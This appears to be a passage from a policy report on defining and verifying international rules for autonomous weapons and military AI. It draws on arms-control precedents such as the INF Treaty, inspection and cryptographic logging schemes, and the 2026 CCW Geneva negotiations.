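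A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, at least for large ones, because bomb racks and gun mounts are visible from outside. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would prefer such a ban for that reason, but says that about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. Even that ban would be hard to check for quadcopters, since a soldier can tape a grenade to almost any of them.

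### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, starts from the premise that an arms agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn other secrets. Two properties of a technology make this balance easier or harder to achieve.

The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the equipment's appearance, on whether military and civilian versions are developed and deployed separately, and on how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. Low distinguishability makes more monitoring necessary. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheap it is to use more of it. High integration makes monitoring riskier because inspectors can learn more about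 a country's other military equipment. An inspector in a drone factory, for example, may learn a lot about the country's other drones, whereas one in a uranium plant learns little about its tanks.

The theory makes four predictions:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear material) |
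| **Many uses** | Agreement possible with limited inspections or none (warships, tanks) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were visibly different. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed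 between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 29 cases and coded 23 as strongly supporting it and none as contradicting it. Some of this coding seems too generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no agreement limits them, but probably few governments ever wanted one. The usefulness of drones and cyber weapons could explain the lack of treaties on them as well as the theory does.

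The theory also compares military technology with civilian technology, while a rule on autonomy has to distinguish between two military versions of the same weapon. A Reaper is obviously a military aircraft, but its shape doesn't show whether a person or software picks its targets. The table therefore adds that question to the theory's two variables.

| System | Distinct from civilian technology? | Visible whether it picks its own targets? | Uses of the technology | Likely position |
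|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Yes | The ability is public, the current setting is not | Many, across warships | Limited inspections |
| Harpy | Yes | Mostly, from its radar seeker | Few | Best prospects |
| Cheap quadcopter | No | No | Very many | Dead zone |
| Swarm of 1,000 | Hardly, before launch | Perhaps, if there are too few operators | Very many | Dead zone |
| Decision-support system | No | No, since a setting could send its output straight to weapons | Many | Dead zone |
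| Cyberattack agent | No | No | Very many | Dead zone |
| General-purpose model | No | No | Very many | Dead zone |

Vaynman and Volpe left components and support functions out of their data, so applying their theory to the decision-support system and the general-purpose model goes beyond their evidence. But they predict that controls on military AI will fail for the same two reasons. The two systems that fit best are the oldest, and other systems worry people more.

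### How the missile treaty failed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 defined the weapons it banned about as clearly as a treaty can. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspections ended in 2001. Vaynman and Volpe explain that officials on both sides had worried about inspectors seeing other weapons and factories.

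While the inspections lasted, they could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones even when the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. They point out that AI has no equivalent measurement.

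The treaty collapsed over a later Russian missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account, in which Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

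The United States had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, according to press reports, but publicly accused Russia only in 2014 and did not name the missile until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the 9M729 but said it had flown less than 480 km at its maximum range. Two meetings of the treaty's dispute commission failed to resolve the disagreement. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a canister on the ground could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty that August.

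Better evidence came six years later. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and a military source who said one flew more than 1,200 km. Reuters also examined pictures of fragments marked 9M729 from a village over 600 km from Russian territory. Ukraine is an interested party, and Russia may have improved the missile since 2019, but the claim of a 480 km range now looks very weak.

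Longer inspections might not have saved the treaty, because inspectors visiting designated sites cannot see how far a missile flies. Russia's own complaint, that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, resembles the problem with drones even more closely. The State Department replied that the launchers lacked the necessary software and fire-control equipment, but Russia could not confirm this. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a cruise missile on land from a launcher of the same family.

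### Counting hardware and watching tests

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists precedents for armies accepting counts, such as counting the warheads on deployed missiles and the continuous monitoring of certain sites under START. A count reveals how much equipment an army has and where it keeps it. Counting could be used to enforce a cap on large drones, but it would not show who or what picks their targets.

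Inspectors have no reliable way to count copies of software. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE LAWS would have let states keep unlawful autonomous weapons for training and developing countermeasures, "only in the minimum quantity necessary", and then required them to destroy the weapons. An inspector could watch a state crush fifty drones, but if a program made the drones unlawful, nobody could show that every copy of it had been deleted.

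Counting AI chips has a similar weakness. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces distinguishing permitted computations from forbidden ones. Fujimoto and Benz call for research on whether limits on computing would work better for military AI than for AI in general. Such limits may be worth trying for command software that runs on very large models, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concedes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

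Watching tests is a more promising way to check compliance. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials, and that large trials are hard to hide. European states already observe one another's manoeuvres, and the United States built its case against Russia's 9M729 missile on flight tests. But armies limit what observers may see, because observers learn something about performance and tactics.

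A test can prove that a drone is autonomous if the drone finds and hits a target that nobody chose for it while jammers block its radio, but no test can prove that a drone isn't autonomous, because the owner may have switched that mode off. An army could also split its trials, as Russia did, by testing flight and weapons outdoors and target recognition in a simulator.

### Inspecting code

Inspectors who read a weapon's software might find that it contained no autonomous attack mode at the time. Altmann argues that this is not enough. Armed forces would find the inspection much too intrusive, since the code also reveals what the weapon can recognise and how to fool it, and the owner could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

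Even full access to a neural network might not settle whether it complies with a definition. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for working out what a network does internally have not produced evidence that all experts would accept. They propose that rivals first agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share.

No treaty seems to have given a rival's inspectors access to weapon code. The nearest civilian precedent is a centre in England that the Chinese company Huawei funded from 2010. Security-cleared staff there examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment, supervised by British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board still could not be sure that the code the staff had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei was cooperating because it wanted to keep its customers, and an army at war would have less reason to help.

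Some recent proposals would check compliance without showing anyone the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions zero-knowledge code review, which would confirm a fact about a program without revealing the program. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests putting tamper-resistant chips in drones to confirm what limits their software contains, but calls the idea speculative. Its companion, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that an owner could stop the verification at any time. It also raises the question of how another state could check that the chip was properly built into the weapon without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. A chip also proves little if a soldier can plug in a second processor.

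*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes chips that would enforce legal limits by stopping a device if an authority withdrew its permission to operate. Armies will probably refuse these chips because they would be a real constraint. An enemy might learn to trigger the stop, and American policy since June 2026 has been to make sure that no company can switch off AI that troops depend on.

### Logs of human commands

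Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to stop looking for a hidden ability and check each attack afterwards. Their method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. In Altmann's 2024 version the scheme works like this:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, her hands on the controls, her commands, and who she and her commander were. The army keeps the record.
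2. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time.
3. The station sends that code to a second glass box on the weapon, which has its own record of when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors collect the codes regularly. Months later they ask for some of the original records, at random or because an attack looked suspicious, and compute the hashes again.

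If the hashes match, the army has not altered the record since the attack. The two times show whether the command came before the shot. An enemy can learn nothing useful from the hashes, and the video should have lost most of its military value by the time the army hands it over.

No army appears to have tried the scheme, and Altmann says it still needs development, testing and a systematic study of how it could be cheated. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) credits the American physicist Richard Garwin with a related proposal in 1990, that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare their forces in Europe. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. That seems right for a Reaper, but Ukraine makes millions of small drones a year, and fitting each with a sealed, registered box would be a serious burden.

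Small attack drones also destroy themselves in the attack, so Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just beforehand and that the station store both codes. But jamming often cuts the link at that point. A missing record could then mean either a breach or a jammed radio, and an army that broke the rule could blame jamming.

A log can show how long an operator took to approve a target, but not whether she thought about it, though a long series of 20-second approvals would raise doubts. A log also cannot show what a drone is capable of. It can help establish whether an attack falls under the Geneva text's exception for attacks in which people choose the specific target. That exception may be the only part of the text's definition that anyone can check.

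### Investigating after an incident

Investigators can examine wreckage, radio recordings and witnesses' accounts without the attacker's cooperation. This has worked for missiles and chemicals, which leave parts and residues, but less well for autonomy. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya the year before could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

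Wreckage can show that a drone had the hardware to run recognition software. Ukrainian military intelligence found a small Nvidia computer powerful enough to do so in Russia's V2U drone. It is harder to determine what the software did on the drone's last flight. Altmann suggests also looking at the pattern of an attack for signs such as reactions too fast for a person, or more separate groups of drones than an army could plausibly have operators for.

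People are often the best source of evidence about compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, partly because these people can report on compliance with loosely worded commitments that no technical check could cover. Defectors did much to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had been running for well over a decade.

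### Treaties without inspectors

Arms control does not always need verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, none of which has compliance measures. The Mine Ban Convention relies on reports from its parties and has a procedure for inquiries, but the campaigners who publish the Landmine Monitor do much of the checking. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of private companies involved, the spread of research skills and the overlap with peaceful biology, and they expect verification to be even harder for military AI.

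These treaties hold best when a state would give up the weapon even if a rival secretly kept it. An army without blinding lasers is at very little disadvantage against an army that has them. Mines are more useful, but they stay in the ground and injure people, so a party that lays many of them will probably be found out. When the military need for mines grew, inspections made no difference. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine convention between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

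Even a minor breach can lead a rival to leave a treaty. James Mattis, then the incoming US defence secretary, said in 2017 that the 9M729 missile gave Russia no "significant military advantage", but the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty two years later.

A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people might hold on trust alone for a while, if enough armies found such weapons repugnant or unreliable. A similar ban on drones that find vehicles by themselves would be much less likely to hold, because these drones keep working when jamming has cut off the pilot. The Geneva text currently leaves legal reviews to each state, as Türkiye put on record when it joined the consensus (United Nations transcript). That is tolerable for a non-binding text. In a war like the one in Ukraine, a side that had promised to leave the autonomous mode switched off would probably break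 that promise once it began losing most of its drones to jamming.

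## Whether rules on use can replace weapon categories

If inspectors cannot tell a drone that finds its own targets from one that needs a pilot, governments could regulate how armies use both. Some governments argue that international humanitarian law already does this, so autonomous weapons do not need their own legal category.

### The case for existing law

IHL applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. A commander who sends drones to kill everyone in a crowded market commits a war crime whether or not the drones fall under paragraph 25 of the Geneva text. Weapon reviews should stop any weapon that no army could use lawfully. General rules also remain useful as weapons change, because they don't rely on a weapon definition that engineers could design around.

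Russia made this case in September 2026 at a meeting to prepare the CCW Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce harm. He considered human control important but wanted its forms and methods "left up to states to decide". *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States prefers guidelines to a treaty because IHL already provides a framework, and that Russia, India and Türkiye agree. Türkiye put on record that the Geneva text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (United Nations transcript).

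An American objection in Geneva showed a weakness in this argument. On 3 September the US delegate opposed a sentence saying that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", because the CCW's protocols have separate rules for mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. He was right, but states wrote those protocols because many thought the general rules were not enough for those weapons.

The argument also relies on weapon reviews, which fewer than 20 states are known to carry out. Some of the governments that rely on existing law resisted firmer wording on reviews. Türkiye objected to language taken from Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. Russia and the United States opposed a paragraph on reviewing weapons again after significant changes, which are routine for software. Some of the difficulty was in the drafting.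 Britain noted that the paragraph was about whether the modification complied with IHL, when it should have been about whether armies could still use the modified weapon lawfully.

IHL's rules also apply largely to each attack separately. Suppose each drone strike has a 1 percent chance of killing a civilian, and each target is important enough to justify that risk. An army that carries out 10,000 such strikes would kill about 100 civilians, even though every strike may have been lawful. IHL sets no limit on the total, which matters more if autonomy lets an army strike far more often.

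Another objection concerns responsibility. According to the Chair of the Geneva talks, some states see accountability gaps because IHL places obligations on states and people, not machines (Al-Monitor, 2026). If software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the state is still responsible, but a prosecutor may be unable to prove that anyone meant to attack an ambulance.

Finally, rules on attacks do little to restrict possession and sales. Under a paragraph in the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with international humanitarian law. The Chair removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language,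 while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Germany, Ireland and Brazil regretted the removal but expected to return to the subject in later negotiations. Even with the paragraph, export officials would have had little basis for blocking sales, because few weapons are impossible to use lawfully.

### A duty of human judgement and control

States that want new rules could require people to keep control of a weapon without first settling exactly how autonomous it is. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its suggested measures included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. It also required systems to have a means of timely deactivation or a mechanism such as self-destruction.

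Limits on use reduce harm even if the software is no better. If each attack has a 0.3 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, a swarm that makes 1,000 attacks will make about three mistakes per launch on average. If its commander limits it to 20 attacks, it will average about one mistake every 17 launches. The limit also helps if one drone's error spreads to all the others, because the swarm can make at most 20 wrong attacks instead of 1,000.

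Under rules on use, the definition only has to determine who owes the duty, so misclassifying a borderline weapon does less harm than it would under a ban. For example, it hardly matters whether the definition includes the cheap quadcopter. It follows the object its pilot picked, attacks once and flies for a few minutes, so it would comply with almost any sensible limit.

The targeting decision-support system is a much worse fit. It carries out no attacks, so limits on flight time or area mean little for it. The important questions are how long an officer has to check each recommendation and what evidence he can see. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. The figure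 shows why a limit on approvals per officer might be useful, though it does not show that anyone rushed, since many officers may have shared the checking.

The December draft had no such limit. It did ask states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, but only for lethal autonomous weapon systems. The provision therefore does not cover decision-support systems, where automation bias is probably the biggest problem. A rough definition is not enough for these systems, because the duty has to either name them or apply to all targeting.

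States also disagree about how firm the duty should be. The 3 September draft added "as feasible" to the paragraph on exercising human judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into a "discretionary operational preference". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots feared that governments would choose which measures to follow. A flexible standard is reasonable up to a point, since a Phalanx gun on a ship in mid-ocean can safely stay on automatic for much longer than one in a busy harbour. But the military using the weapon also decides what the context requires.

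### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

In the final week, Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Cuba, Panama and Peru defended a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. This approach makes a broad definition easier to accept, because a government can agree that its Phalanx guns are autonomous weapons without having to give them up.

A two-tier scheme needs two definitions, however, and the one that separates banned weapons from regulated ones has to be precise. The December draft banned the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. Those uses are already illegal, so the ban adds emphasis but few new restrictions. China's 2022 division of weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" was also a two-tier scheme, and its banned tier covered almost no weapons.

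Delegates nevertheless argued over how to word the prohibition. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", which it called a change of style. Norway agreed that the two phrases meant roughly the same thing, but wanted to keep the word "prohibited" so that the two tiers would be visible in any later treaty. That is a sensible precaution, but making a tier visible would achieve little if it contained nothing new.

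Neither the quadcopter nor the decision-support system currently falls into either tier, because a person chooses the target in both cases. If states widened the outer definition to include them, both would fall into the regulated tier. The quadcopter's owner would have to train pilots and review the weapon, which a responsible army should do anyway. Users of the decision-support system might have to keep records and allow time for checks. A two-tier treaty could cover both without banning either if the rules for the regulated tier suited software as well as drones.

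### Drawing the line by target

The ICRC would assign weapons to the banned tier according to what they attack. In its August 2026 working paper, it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the Mine Ban Convention. The ban would also cover any system whose target profile, the pattern its sensors look for, represents people. It would apply to systems "designed or used" in this way, so a system designed for another purpose would be banned if it were used like this.

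The ICRC gives three main reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. A machine may attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, police forces might adopt the same weapons, and armed groups could acquire or modify them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations of the laws of war. Armies could cite a trench line with no civilians for miles as a realistic exception, though a drone there might still attack a soldier who is trying to surrender.

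The ICRC's second proposal would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning but has returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to change status while a drone is searching for it.

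This limit suits the Harpy, which hunts radars, although its users would have to keep it away from civilian radars. It would hamper armies in a war like Ukraine's, where soldiers and supplies often travel in vans, pickups and cars. A pickup is a military objective only because of how it is used, so an autonomous drone could not hunt pickups even if soldiers were driving all of them. The ban on targeting people is also hard to apply to a drone that looks for motorcycles, because its target profile is a vehicle but its strike would almost certainly hit the rider.

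Rules on use still require a definition of an autonomous weapon. Israel's Lavender software looks for people, and it falls outside the ICRC's proposed ban only because officers make the final choice. Similarly, a pilot can lock a quadcopter onto a running soldier and let the software finish the attack. The proposal would allow this weapon if "autonomous" means that the machine chooses the target, but it might prohibit it if the word also covers a machine that only follows a target. Few armies at war would accept the wider meaning, since Ukrainian and Russian pilots attack soldiers with small drones every day.

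### A broad definition with an annex of examples

States could also adopt a general definition and attach a list of examples that they update as weapons change. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals are a partial precedent.

For AI weapons, the examples would have to describe a system in a particular mode. An annex could state that a quadcopter meets the definition when it searches an area by itself, but not when it attacks only the object its pilot selected. It could also state that a decision-support system meets the definition when the software sends orders straight to weapons, but not when officers examine the evidence for each target. An entry on an officer who approves targets every few seconds would be the most useful, because the main text of paragraph 25 does not settle that case, but it would also be the hardest to agree on.

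Some of the preparatory work has been done. UNODA lists four workshops, held during the final session, in which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, took delegates through realistic combat scenarios. The scenarios cover how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but states could adapt them to examine which systems belong in the category.

The main weakness is the amendment procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to the lists takes effect if no party objects within 90 days, and if one does, a two-thirds majority can still adopt it. The CCW works by consensus, so any state could keep its own weapon off the list. Updates to the Wassenaar export lists stalled for the same reason. If the annex were exhaustive, the rules would not cover a new weapon until states added it. If it only gave examples, officials would still have to apply the general definition to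 every new case, although they would have something to compare the weapon with.

### The safeguards removed in September 2026

The duties in the Geneva text became weaker over the summer. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. According to NV, The Washington Post described a closed session of roughly 15 hours in which each country had about ten lawyers. The GGE finished in the early hours of 5 September.

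| Safeguard | When it left the text |
|---|---|
| Limit on use to military objects | By July 2026 |
| Paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems | 3 September |
| Requirement that systems be explainable | 3 September |
| Requirements that systems be predictable, reliable and traceable | Final session |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Final session |
| Human review of targets identified by AI | Final session |
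| Duty to take the rules into account in design and development | Final session |

Human Rights Watch objected in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), that the December draft had dropped the wording on predictability, and the July draft restored it.

Some of the objections to these words were substantive. Israel said it was unclear what standard "traceable" set or how it related to IHL, and the United States wanted to delete the sub-paragraph or do much more work on it. Türkiye argued that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learning system, or of a human operator, and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably". But Pakistan accepted qualifiers and said it was not seeking absolute predictability, and a delegate from Nottingham University proposed a definition for each term. States could probably have compromised with more time.

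The loss of human review is harder to assess. A rule that a person must check every target before a strike would nearly ban autonomous weapons, since by definition they can attack without that check. The December draft was milder and called for a human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander could make that assessment for a whole operation before launch.

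The United States already accepts similar duties at home. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that also relays the Washington Post, notes that several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble the deleted wording. The Pentagon can revise its directive at any time, and was doing so during the talks. It would have less freedom to depart from an international text, even a non-binding one.

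These deletions matter more because paragraph 25 is broad. It puts the Phalanx, which navies have tested for decades, in the same category as an untested swarm that hunts people. A reliability requirement would have distinguished them, because the gun's owners could produce test records and the swarm's owners might have none. Without such requirements, putting a weapon in the category adds little to what IHL already demands. Some predictability is still necessary in practice, since, as Switzerland's question implied, a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects would struggle to comply with IHL. But the text no longer contains a separate standard that a reviewer can cite.

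### Wide scope or strong duties

A government will accept a broad definition more readily if few obligations follow from it. The American directive covers many weapons but bans none, while the protocol on blinding lasers bans a narrow class completely. In Geneva, the states with the most to lose accepted a wide scope and then removed many of the duties.

Supporters of wide scope can argue that a narrow category is easy to evade. If a treaty banned only autonomous weapons that target people, an army could describe its software as a vehicle detector and retrain it later. A broad text also covers weapons nobody has thought of yet, and later negotiators can add duties to it, though they may not succeed because the governments that removed the duties can block their return.

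The argument for strong duties on a narrow class of weapons is that they force armies and manufacturers to change their plans. A company cannot sell a banned weapon to a party that obeys the treaty, but it can sell almost anything under a rule that requires appropriate control. Export officials also need a definite class of goods, which a duty on commanders does not give them. But a narrow ban leaves out a great deal, including every decision-support system and most of the drones now in use.

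Many governments want both. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states that favour negotiations based on the Geneva text, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the parties. These states endorsed versions from before the final deletions, so their endorsements are not evidence that they support the weaker text. A majority is also not enough under the consensus rule, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

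The majority could write its own treaty outside the CCW, as other groups of states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That treaty could ban autonomous weapons that target people even if Russia and the United States did not consent. It would bind only the states that joined, and Ukraine would have little reason to join while it is at war with Russia.
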